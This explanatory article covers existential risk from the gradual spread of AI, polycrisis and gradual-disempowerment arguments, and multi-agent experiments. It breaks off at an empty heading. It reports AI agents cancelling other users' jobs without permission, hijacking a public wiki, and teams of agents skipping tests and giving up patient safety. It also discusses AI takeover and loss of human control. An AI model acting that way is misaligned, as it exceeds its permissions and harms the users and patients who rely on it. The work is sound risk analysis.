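# Existential risk from the cumulative spread of AI, and from military AI beyond democratic oversight

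## What does it mean for the spread of AI to threaten humanity's future?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will end humanity's long-term prospects, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors in a condition from which they never recover. Most writing on the subject concerns a machine far more capable than people that pursues its own goal and takes control. A smaller literature concerns the spread of AI through ordinary use, as companies, governments and armed forces adopt it for reasons that make sense to them. Each adoption does limited harm or adds a little dependence, and the total eventually becomes irreparable. Armed forces matter especially because they can kill on a large scale and their secrecy makes them hard for voters, legislatures and courts to watch.

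### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the destruction itself. Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that people cannot escape. A collapse that leaves a remote chance of recovery still qualifies if "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", according to a passage quoted in the research group Convergence Analysis's guide to the term.

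Most disasters fall well short of this standard. Ord explicitly excludes "new dark ages", terrible though they would be. The great bubonic plagues killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions they struck, according to the blog text *existential risk and future of humanity* (2020), and civilisation there faltered and then recovered. Whether a disaster is existential therefore depends on whether people can ever rebuild what they lost, not on the death toll alone.

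The concept of existential catastrophe is hard to apply because nobody living through a disaster can observe that it is permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and uses powerful AI to make its rule unbreakable. Only the inner circle knows that the rule is unbreakable, so everyone else organises resistance and rationally hopes for a recovery that cannot come. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that people who later discovered the truth would only be learning about it. If so, a society could lose all chance of recovery while its members still had good reason to think recovery was possible.

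The arguments about the spread of AI concern three end states:

- **Unrecoverable collapse.** In one of Greaves's examples, nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never re-emerges.
- **Permanent rule by a few.** A small group takes control of the state, or of the whole world, and technology removes every means of dislodging it.
- **Lasting loss of human influence.** People go on living, perhaps in comfort, but no longer steer the economy, the culture or the state, and cannot regain the ability to do so.

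Loss of influence is the most disputable item on this list. Greaves points out that replacing humans as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the successors are intelligent and sentient or if they create large numbers of beings with good lives. Ord's examples of dystopia, as Convergence Analysis reports them, include a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. Loss of influence therefore meets the definition only if the future that follows is far worse than the one people could otherwise have had, which is partly a judgement about values.

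### One decisive event, or many smaller ones

The second element of Ord's account is timing. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. In the same quotation, Ord calls a true existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, likewise write of a terrible event, such as an asteroid strike that wipes out intelligent life. Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive" for the corresponding AI risk, which is the risk of existential catastrophe from one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI (one that surpasses human abilities).

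Some arguments hold that the spread of AI could threaten humanity's future even if no system is superintelligent and no single failure is large. In what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, smaller AI-caused disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse. The trigger may be something that a healthier society would have absorbed. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a similar idea, the polycrisis, in which several harms interact and together do far more damage than the sum of each alone. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in running the economy, culture and the state, may have no trigger at all.

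The two pictures are closer than the quoted words suggest. In passages on climate change collected by Convergence Analysis, Ord places the catastrophe at the point of no return, even if the worst effects arrive much later. A slow process can have a point of no return too. The arguments from spread mainly dispute that the damage has one cause and that anyone would recognise the decisive moment when it came.

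One of the definitions that Greaves considers fits gradual loss without strain. It compares the expected value of humanity's future at two dates, where expected value means the average over all the ways the future could go, weighted by the chance of each. If immediate and painless extinction at the earlier date marks zero on the scale, an existential catastrophe occurs between the dates when

V₁ − V₂ > α × V₁

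Here V₁ is the expected value at the earlier date, V₂ is the expected value at the later one, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but would also accept 50%. The loss can be gradual. Suppose twenty successive setbacks each remove 11% of the remaining value. Each is far below the 90% threshold, but together they leave less than 10% of the original value, so the period as a whole counts as a catastrophe. The definition's weak point is its use of the word "chance". Greaves wants chances to be objective, so that a catastrophe can occur before anyone has evidence of it, but concedes that it is hard to say which theory of the world they should be based on.

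### AI models and AI agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A general-purpose model can do many tasks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) lists writing, coding, translating and generating images. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself. A model asked how to fix a software fault can reply with advice, while an agent can open the files, change the code, run it, read the error message and try again. This difference affects how much people depend on AI, because someone who receives advice still has to act on it, while someone who delegates to an agent may see only the result.

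AI is very widely used. More than 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT every week, and over 100 million of them pay, according to company figures from a press briefing reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 brief that relays a Bloomberg story. In February the weekly total was 900 million, and more than 9 million paying business users used it for work. DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, an automatically generated brief that attributes some of its figures to OpenAI's head of consumer products, Adam Fry, reports that users make about a fifth as many search-type queries as Google receives and generate 1.5 billion images a week, and that 250 million people a week use the voice function. These company figures show how many people use a consumer product, but they are little evidence of whether a power grid, a bank or a ministry could still function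 without AI.

### Three military uses

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions, such as striking a particular target, to a person who decides. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon if the pilot chooses what to strike, however advanced its electronics.

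The remaining use is in nuclear command and control, the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state orders, releases or holds back nuclear weapons. Ord recounts an episode that illustrates how much can depend on the people and procedures. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship was dropping depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, whose consent the rules required, agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, the consent of those two officers would have been enough. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was also necessary, and he refused.

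AI could play several roles in such an arrangement without anyone giving it authority to launch. It could check sensor data for signs of an attack, pass on or rank messages, or advise the officer who has to consent. Each role would affect what the humans in the chain believe when they decide.

### Democratic oversight

Democratic oversight is the power of voters, legislatures, courts and the press to authorise, fund, inspect, correct and stop what the armed forces do. Authorisation happens before the armed forces act, as when a legislature votes to go to war or passes a law permitting a type of weapon. Each budget gives a legislature another chance to refuse funding. Inspection includes committee hearings, audits, disclosure in court and journalism. Correction means changing conduct that has gone wrong, through new rules, a court order or the dismissal of whoever was responsible. Stopping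 means ending the programme or operation altogether.

These powers depend on each other, and the others depend heavily on inspection. A court cannot correct a targeting error that nobody has disclosed. A legislature that funds a system it does not understand has approved little more than the price. Oversight can therefore weaken while every law that establishes it stays in force.

### The argument in five claims

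Bales divides the polycrisis model into three claims, that there will be several harms, that they will interact, and that the result will be catastrophic, and assesses each one separately. The broader argument from spread, with the military part included, needs five:

1. AI spreads into critical functions, meaning those whose failure would do wide damage, such as power supply, finance, public administration and defence.
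2. Harm or dependence builds up in those functions.
3. Institutions do not correct the build-up in time.
4. A trigger, or slow drift, makes the result permanent.
5. Military AI raises the stakes and weakens the institutions that would do the correcting.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. AI could have billions of users and still play only a minor role in the systems that keep a society alive. It could become central to those systems without the harm growing, if defences improve as fast as threats do. Bales mentions one such possibility, that AI strengthens cyber defence more than cyber attack, but sets it aside to study the cases where things go badly. This is a reasonable way to examine a danger. It makes a case for taking the danger seriously, which is all Bales sets out to do, but it doesn't estimate how likely the danger is.

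The claim about institutions is probably the most important one. Bales assumes that change will be slow enough for people to keep engaging with it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. If so, people will have time to notice a build-up and act on it. Anyone who expects catastrophe by this route therefore has to explain why people will fail to use that time, whereas someone who expects a takeover within days does not.

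History gives some reason to doubt that the harm would be permanent. Ord notes that before the Industrial Revolution 19 out of 20 people lived on less than the equivalent of two dollars a day, compared with one in ten when Ord was writing, and that life expectancy has risen from between 20 and 30 years to 72. People have wrongly predicted the end of this progress for centuries, which, for Ord, appears to put the burden of proof on the pessimist. Ord answers that the situation changed with the first atomic bomb, when humanity began to acquire the means to destroy itself, and that a long record of recovery from smaller shocks is weak evidence about a shock of that size. This answer works best for war. It is less clear that it covers a slow loss of influence, which involves no sudden shock and has few close historical parallels.

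Because the first four claims form a chain, moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. These percentages only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. The calculation covers only one route, and the three end states could come about by different routes, so the total risk is higher than the risk from any one of them.

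The military claim is separate from the chain. People could lose their influence over the economy and the state without any armed conflict, and an autonomous weapon could help start a war in a society where AI had done no cumulative damage. But if the military claim is true, it makes two of the other claims more likely. Weaker oversight of the armed forces leaves errors uncorrected for longer, and a war, especially a nuclear one, is among the few events that could plausibly prevent a damaged society from ever recovering.

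## How could many limited harms add up to a lasting collapse?

A healthy society repairs the damage from a power cut, a market panic or a wave of faked news. For harms of this size to end in collapse, the damage has to outlast its cause, spread to other parts of society and leave people less able to deal with the next problem. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and Bales's polycrisis model are both attempts to explain how AI could cause such a collapse.

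### Four steps to a threshold

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which treats society as a network of connected parts and traces how a change in one part affects the others. A failing power grid illustrates the four steps. First, a power station breaks down, which is the initial disturbance, or perturbation. The disturbance then propagates as the station's load shifts to the lines and stations around it. Some of those lines overload and shut down, which amplifies the original fault by putting more load on the rest. Eventually the grid crosses a threshold, and one more small failure blacks out a whole region, although the same failure would have done little an hour earlier.

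With AI, the disturbance might be a bug in one model. It would affect every program that relies on the model's output, and corrupted data could enter the training data of other models. The fault could then grow through an error cascade, in which each system builds on the mistakes of the one before it, or through a feedback loop, in which the effects return to their starting point and grow with each cycle. The accumulative hypothesis applies this reasoning to many AI systems at once. Each system reaches only a cluster of institutions, whereas a superintelligence could reach nearly everything. The danger comes from disturbances that combine and strengthen each other.

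Kasirzadeh looks at economic, political and military subsystems. In the economy, AI replaces routine mental work, especially in middle-skilled service jobs, and the gains go mostly to people who already have the resources to adapt, so inequality grows with each round of automation. In politics, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Kasirzadeh discusses the military subsystem in the least detail. Military uses of AI influence which technologies states develop and how power is distributed among them, and Kasirzadeh suggests that these effects could reinforce each other, but doesn't work through an example.

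### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm MISTER" scenario is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, AI assistants run much of daily life. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

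Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. People protest and riot, and years of disinformation have divided them so deeply that order is hard to restore. Small errors in AI systems, tolerable in normal times, become serious and spread through healthcare and communication networks. Governments, busy with their own emergencies, fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

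The figures in this thought experiment are part of the story, not forecasts. Some of its causal links are much better supported than others.

| Link in the scenario | Support that Kasirzadeh offers |
|---|---|
| AI worsens manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and access to biological weapons | Argued, with published research on each harm, including a study of whether drug-discovery software could design nerve-agent-like compounds |
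| Failures spread through connected systems | Argued, with research on power grids and financial markets |
| Harms in different parts of society strengthen each other | Partly argued: plausible loops, but no measure of their size |
| Blackouts lead to market collapse, unrest and war | Narrated |
| Society never recovers | Narrated; the text calls recovery extremely challenging |

The step from limited harms to an existential catastrophe lacks support, so someone can accept the first two rows of the table in full and still expect society to recover. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds for others to work out, and says that researchers still have to build dynamic models of the feedback and validate them with historical data and experiments.

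### Harms that weaken the response

Bales says more about why recovery might fail. The first of the model's three claims, HARMS, rests on seven kinds of damage. Four come from deliberate misuse: cyberattacks, surveillance (including software that infers private facts from public data), disinformation, and weapons. The others are accidents, lower wages or higher unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. This claim is fairly easy to support because it doesn't require all seven to happen or any of them to be enormous. One of the examples, the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, cost £92 million, a serious loss but far from a catastrophe.

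INTERACTION is the more demanding claim. If H stands for the amount of harm, it says that

H(all harms together) ≫ H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ

where each term on the right is the harm that one factor would do alone, and ≫ means "is much greater than". Bales gives a general reason to expect this, which is that some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to any problem at all. Unemployment and inequality can breed unrest and weaken the state. Constant emergencies can use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals, and a long series of them can produce disaster fatigue. Wealthy people who can pay for private clinics and gated communities may not notice the damage or have much reason to stop it. Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

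The final claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm will be existential. The main outcomes Bales considers are extreme concentration of power, a loss of human control over society, and a takeover by AI systems that a stronger society would have resisted. Bales raises collapse only in a footnote, noting that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war. So the two accounts largely agree on the mechanism, a declining ability to cope, but differ on the outcome.

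An invented example shows how much a declining ability to cope could matter. Suppose that a society suffers one serious shock per decade, and that p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances that it never recovers from the first, second and third. The chance of a permanent collapse within 30 years is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

If the chance of non-recovery stays at 0.1% for each of three shocks, the total is about 0.3%. If it rises steadily from 0.1% at the first shock to 2% at the third, the total is about 3%, ten times as much, even though the shocks are no more frequent and need not be any bigger.

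### Assumptions under strain

Bales builds the model on three assumptions about the coming decades: power will remain spread among many governments and companies, people will be able to keep up with the pace of change, and AI agents will not be insatiable. The standard example of an insatiable agent is a machine that conquers the world to make ever more paperclips. The third assumption also rules out agents that pursue harmless-looking goals through radically unexpected strategies.

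Events in 2026 cast the most doubt on the assumption about pace. Bales finished the paper in February 2025 and described the hacking abilities of language models (AI models that work with text) as rudimentary then. By contrast, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes how large numbers of agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. It also describes an industry forecast that a single coding tool, Claude Code, would write over 20% of the public code changes on the platform GitHub by the end of 2026. People can still follow change at this speed, but it is much less certain that a legislature can do so within one term.

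The assumption about agents is also weaker than it was. Paliskara and colleagues point to serious harm that groups of agents have already caused, including an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the hijacking of a public wiki. The agents shared the goal of solving a security task. Hijacking a stranger's website comes close to the unexpected strategies that Bales set aside, though none of this resembles a paperclip machine. The assumption of many centres of power has held up best. The same study tested agents from two American companies and a Chinese one, which suggests that no single actor can ignore everyone else.

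If change does outrun people's ability to follow it, the polycrisis is no less dangerous, because people have less time to repair the damage. The slow route to catastrophe then starts to resemble the sudden one.

### When everything depends on the same part

Members of a network can fail together because they share something. In another invented example, ten systems such as banks, hospitals and power companies each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively never. If all ten adopt the same component, and that component has a 0.1% chance each day of failing and taking every system down with it, the chance of a joint failure rises to about 0.1% a day, or roughly once in three years.

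Each operator would barely notice the difference, because the chance that any one system fails on a given day has risen only from 1% to about 1.1%. If the new component also halved the system's other faults, the figure would fall to about 0.6%, and every operator would be right to consider the change an improvement. Someone would have to look at all ten systems together to see the danger.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a real failure of this kind, although AI did not cause it. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, sent out a faulty update to its protection software for Windows computers. The update was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft put the number of affected devices at about 8.5 million, under 1% of all Windows devices. Yet the outage grounded commercial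 flights and interrupted critical hospital care, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024). It did so much damage because many of the affected computers were in places that other people depended on.

However, about 99% of the affected software was running again by 29 July, ten days after the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The case is therefore evidence that shared components produce joint failures, but not that such failures are permanent. The engineers did not need the broken software to restore the machines. A joint failure would be harder to undo if the engineers also depended on the failed component, which could happen if the same AI model ran hospitals' systems and helped engineers diagnose faults.

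AI adds another kind of dependence, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice even when nothing is broken. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated 50 agents, all built on a GPT model, choosing between roads. After the researchers added a sentence to the instructions warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents built on two other families of models shifted in the same direction but did not all crowd onto one road, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

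A remedy may take little effort. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, depending on how they divided themselves. Groups of Gemini agents completed 5.04 jobs on average. When the researchers gave every agent in a group the same number, the average was 5.50, and when each agent got a different number, it was 7.25. The different numbers gave agents that would otherwise have reasoned alike a basis for choosing differently. This didn't work for agents built on another model, Haiku, which made the same choice whatever numbers they received.

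### A crash that stopped in five seconds

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within an afternoon. The regulators' account begins with one investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on a share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor left the sale to an algorithm, which sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A rule like this can create a feedback loop, because when other automated traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rises and the algorithm sells faster, even if few people want to buy. Share indices that were already down over 4% fell a further 5 to 6% in minutes, according to the regulators' executive summary, which is reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

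Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes. The algorithm that had started the trouble kept selling for almost six more minutes as prices rose. Interrupting the loop was therefore enough for prices to recover, without anyone having to find and remove the cause.

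This is probably the clearest real example of Kasirzadeh's first three steps, and also of a society that had prepared for them. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that within weeks, in June, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a further safeguard, a five-minute halt for any single stock whose price moves by 10% within five minutes. But the case was unusual because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares were falling, so buyers had good reason to return once the selling paused. A five-second pause would not help a city without electricity. Even in the market, such a pause could be too short if major news broke at the same time, as members of the regulators' advisory committee warned in FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

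### Safe agents in unsafe teams

If interaction makes harms worse, the effect should appear even when no single part is defective. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

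Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So better models don't reliably make safer teams, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

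On the sepsis task, teams did worse than single agents mainly because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours in a regression, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4, so the behaviours explained 84% of it. The explanation was much weaker for the news task, where it held consistently for only one model. Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system.

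Those agents worked for the same employer, but Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each served a different user and had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings and compared the teams with a single coordinator acting for everyone. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%.

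More contact between agents does not always improve results. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other successfully booked 81% of urgent patients, against 69.5% for those that could. Conflict between agents does not always hurt the group either. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back each other's jobs without permission, and the group usually scored higher when this happened, though it was bad for the users whose jobs were cancelled.

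These experiments are good evidence that a system can be unsound even when each of its parts is sound, but they are weak evidence for a polycrisis. Every run starts afresh, so nothing accumulates from one to the next, and the losses are simulated. The failures were also fairly easy to fix. In the clinic, clearer instructions to every agent raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from about 70% to 95%, above the 84% achieved with a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues caution that a team lead may not be available in systems that nobody designed. Unlike a software team, the world economy and international politics have no manager who can appoint one.

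### Does repair keep pace with erosion?

When civilisations collapsed in the past, people elsewhere carried on or later rebuilt. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that today's world is far more closely connected, so a crisis in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid did. But vaccines and the knowledge of how to treat Covid also spread worldwide, and societies survived. Close connections do remove one protection that earlier collapses had, which was unaffected neighbours who could help or take over. That is a reason to expect a modern collapse to be wider, but the accumulative hypothesis includes no argument that it would be permanent.

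Another objection is that the model is too complex to test. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage because the world is just as complex, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. This is a fair defence of the model's realism but an incomplete reply about testing, because a theory in which society looks healthy until it suddenly breaks is compatible with almost any period of calm.

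The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offers a better answer in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, which takes financial crises as the model for accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Nothing seemed wrong, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, but eventually reserves were so low that a single shock could bring down many banks at once. Central banks now measure fragility before a crisis with stress tests, which calculate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. A comparable test for AI would be to switch off a widely used model for a day, one sector at a time, and record what stops working and how long people take to restore it. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, recovery times should lengthen from year to year as dependence grows. Steady or shorter times would count against it. Such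 a test would be harder to design for AI, because bank regulators know which numbers to look at, while nobody has an agreed measure of a whole society's reserves.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) offers the most thorough criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario, objecting that it contains only reinforcing feedback, in which every harm leads to more harm, and a passive public. The paper makes the same objection to gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. People interpret what a technology is doing to them, organise, and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance this time, because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.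 Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

This response could come before the most advanced AI does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause because they expect superhuman AI. That break then redirects or halts the AI's development. Forecasting disempowerment might therefore help to prevent it.

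The criticism is mostly fair to the scenario, but less so to the theory behind it. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for local recoveries, and citizens in the surveillance loop do resist, although this only brings them more surveillance. Bales concedes that a dramatic accident might reduce other harms by leading to careful regulation, and that AI might make governments more capable, but sets these possibilities aside, as with cyber defence. Resistance also doesn't necessarily repair the damage. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers of the nineteenth century often had only a short-lived effect. A failed revolt can strengthen the order it opposed, and violent resistance may itself be one of the shocks.

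In the invented society with one shock per decade, the two sides could agree on the number of shocks and on the initial 0.1% chance of non-recovery, but disagree about how that chance changes over time. Kasirzadeh and Bales describe a world in which it climbs to 2%, for a total of about 3% over 30 years. If it instead climbs to 1.05% by the second shock, and people are then alarmed enough to bring it back down to 0.1% before the third, the total is about 1.2%. If society learns from every shock and halves the chance each time, the total is below 0.2%, less than if the chance had stayed at 0.1%. Erosion that nobody reverses gets steadily more dangerous. Ten further shocks at 2% each would add up to a chance of about 18%.

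The disagreement is about whether repair keeps pace with erosion. So far, it has done so where the damage was obvious. Regulators changed the trading rules within weeks of the Flash Crash, and CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little more than an hour. Damage that nobody can see may not prompt the same response. In Vredenburgh's account of the banks, because the system could still absorb small failures, they did not lead to stricter rules. A general policy of caution might not help either, since each new use of AI adds so little risk that it looks worthwhile when judged alone. Jedlička also warns against relying on the historical record, because only societies that escaped their technological traps survived to write it.

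## How could people lose influence without any AI rebelling?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a route on which nothing has to fail, unlike the accumulative route, which ends in a collapse that everyone would notice. The economy could grow, elections could take place on schedule and every AI system could do roughly what its owner asked, yet people could still lose the ability to steer any of it. In a conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

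### Control and dependence

Institutions serve people fairly well today, though far from perfectly, partly because people have explicit control over them. Voters can dismiss a government, laws bind companies, and customers can take their money elsewhere. The rest of the reason is that institutions depend on people. A company needs willing staff, a government needs taxpayers and officials, and a television channel needs writers and viewers. When thousands of officials are slow to carry out an unjust order, they limit what a government can do even where no law does. This dependence is easy to overlook because no large institution has ever existed without it.

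AI makes institutions less dependent on people by doing their work. It also weakens people's explicit control over institutions, which has usually relied on that dependence. A boycott hurts less when the customers have little money to withhold, and a strike achieves nothing if the factory runs without the strikers. People can still vote, but there are fewer officials who could leak evidence of wrongdoing or refuse an illegal order. Institutions keep pursuing profit, growth and advantage over their rivals. Those goals overlap with what people want, but when the two conflict, people are less and less able to correct the institution.

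People could begin to lose influence before AI replaces anyone, and without anyone intending it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams win because they are faster, while their human members mostly pass on what the assistant suggests, work that nominally comes from people will express their values less and less.

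### The economy, culture and the state

People have influence in the economy as workers and as buyers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how a large firm might shed workers from the bottom up. In their 2030 example, an AI system does a junior employee's tasks faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The firm first stops hiring juniors, which is less painful than dismissing anyone. A recession or a bad quarter then gives it a reason for layoffs, and as AI systems improve, the cuts reach each next level of seniority. Regulation, unions and clients who prefer dealing with people could slow this process. If it continues, wage earners have less to spend, firms increasingly sell to one another, and consumer spending no longer determines what gets made.

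Until now, cultures that left their followers unable to work or feed themselves have not lasted. Once AI does the work, such cultures can last. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people would struggle to notice losing influence over culture, because culture shapes the preferences they use to judge it. They would experience the change as wanting different things.

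This is a real difficulty, but it makes the claim hard to test. Repeated surveys could show that preferences were drifting even if nobody felt a loss, but not whether the drift was a loss or the ordinary change of mind every generation goes through.

The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Politicians could keep their titles while AI systems advised them on which laws to pass, drafted the laws and carried them out. Each step might improve public services, but it would also replace people whose cooperation the government used to need.

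When people lose influence in one area, they are less able to defend it in others. People with lower wages have less money for unions, newspapers and election campaigns, so they have less say over the laws that protect their wages. A government that uses AI to influence what people read and believe can make it harder for them to organise. A public that sees human judgement as slow and unreliable will do less to defend the human officials who remain.

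In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks why the three areas, which are in reasonable health now, would not keep one another healthy. A co-author of the original paper replied that the links between them can work in either direction, and worried most about the spread of the idea that people should hand power to AI as fast as possible. The reply shows that a downward spiral is possible, but the reason to expect one has to come from outside the spiral, from the money and advantage to be gained by replacing people.

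### What a government gains from its taxpayers

A government that lives on taxes from work has a financial interest in its citizens. Suppose it spends one dollar on schooling, which raises the pupils' later wages by g dollars in today's money, and taxes take a share t of those wages. The government gets back

t × g

Suppose a government taxes wages at 40%, and each dollar it spends on a school raises wages by $3. It gets back $1.20 in tax, so the school pays for itself, and even a finance minister who doesn't care about children has a reason to fund it. If AI then takes over most of the work that school prepares people for, and the same dollar raises wages by only 50 cents, the government gets back 20 cents. The school then survives only if someone with power wants educated citizens for another reason. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to roads, courts, free speech and the safety net,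 all of which make workers more productive.

Citizens also lose a means of protest. When taxes on work supply less of a government's revenue, strikes do less damage to its budget, even if total revenue stays the same. If those taxes supply a share s of revenue and a fraction f of workers go on strike, the government loses about s × f of its income. As an invented example, a strike by one worker in ten costs the government 7% of its income when s is 70%, enough to cause a budget crisis, but only 1% when s is 10%.

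Rich countries are still a long way from this. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that share rises towards what resource-rich states get from their resources. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%.

An obvious remedy is to tax AI, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to legislate before they lose the incentive to do so. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process.) But a state that relies on AI taxes can neglect its people, so the tax protects citizens only if they have a firm claim on the proceeds.

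Many governments might struggle to tax the profits from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which a foreign multinational runs the AI, charges local firms a tax-deductible licence fee and books the profit abroad. A tax on robots misses that profit, because robots are physical machines that earn ordinary returns. A levy on digital services captures it wherever the servers are. The paper also models a tax on the payments leaving the country, with the proceeds paid directly to citizens. This raises a similar amount and produces the lowest inequality, but adds nothing to public savings. A country that adopted none of these measures could lose its tax income from work without gaining any from AI.

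### What oil did to governments

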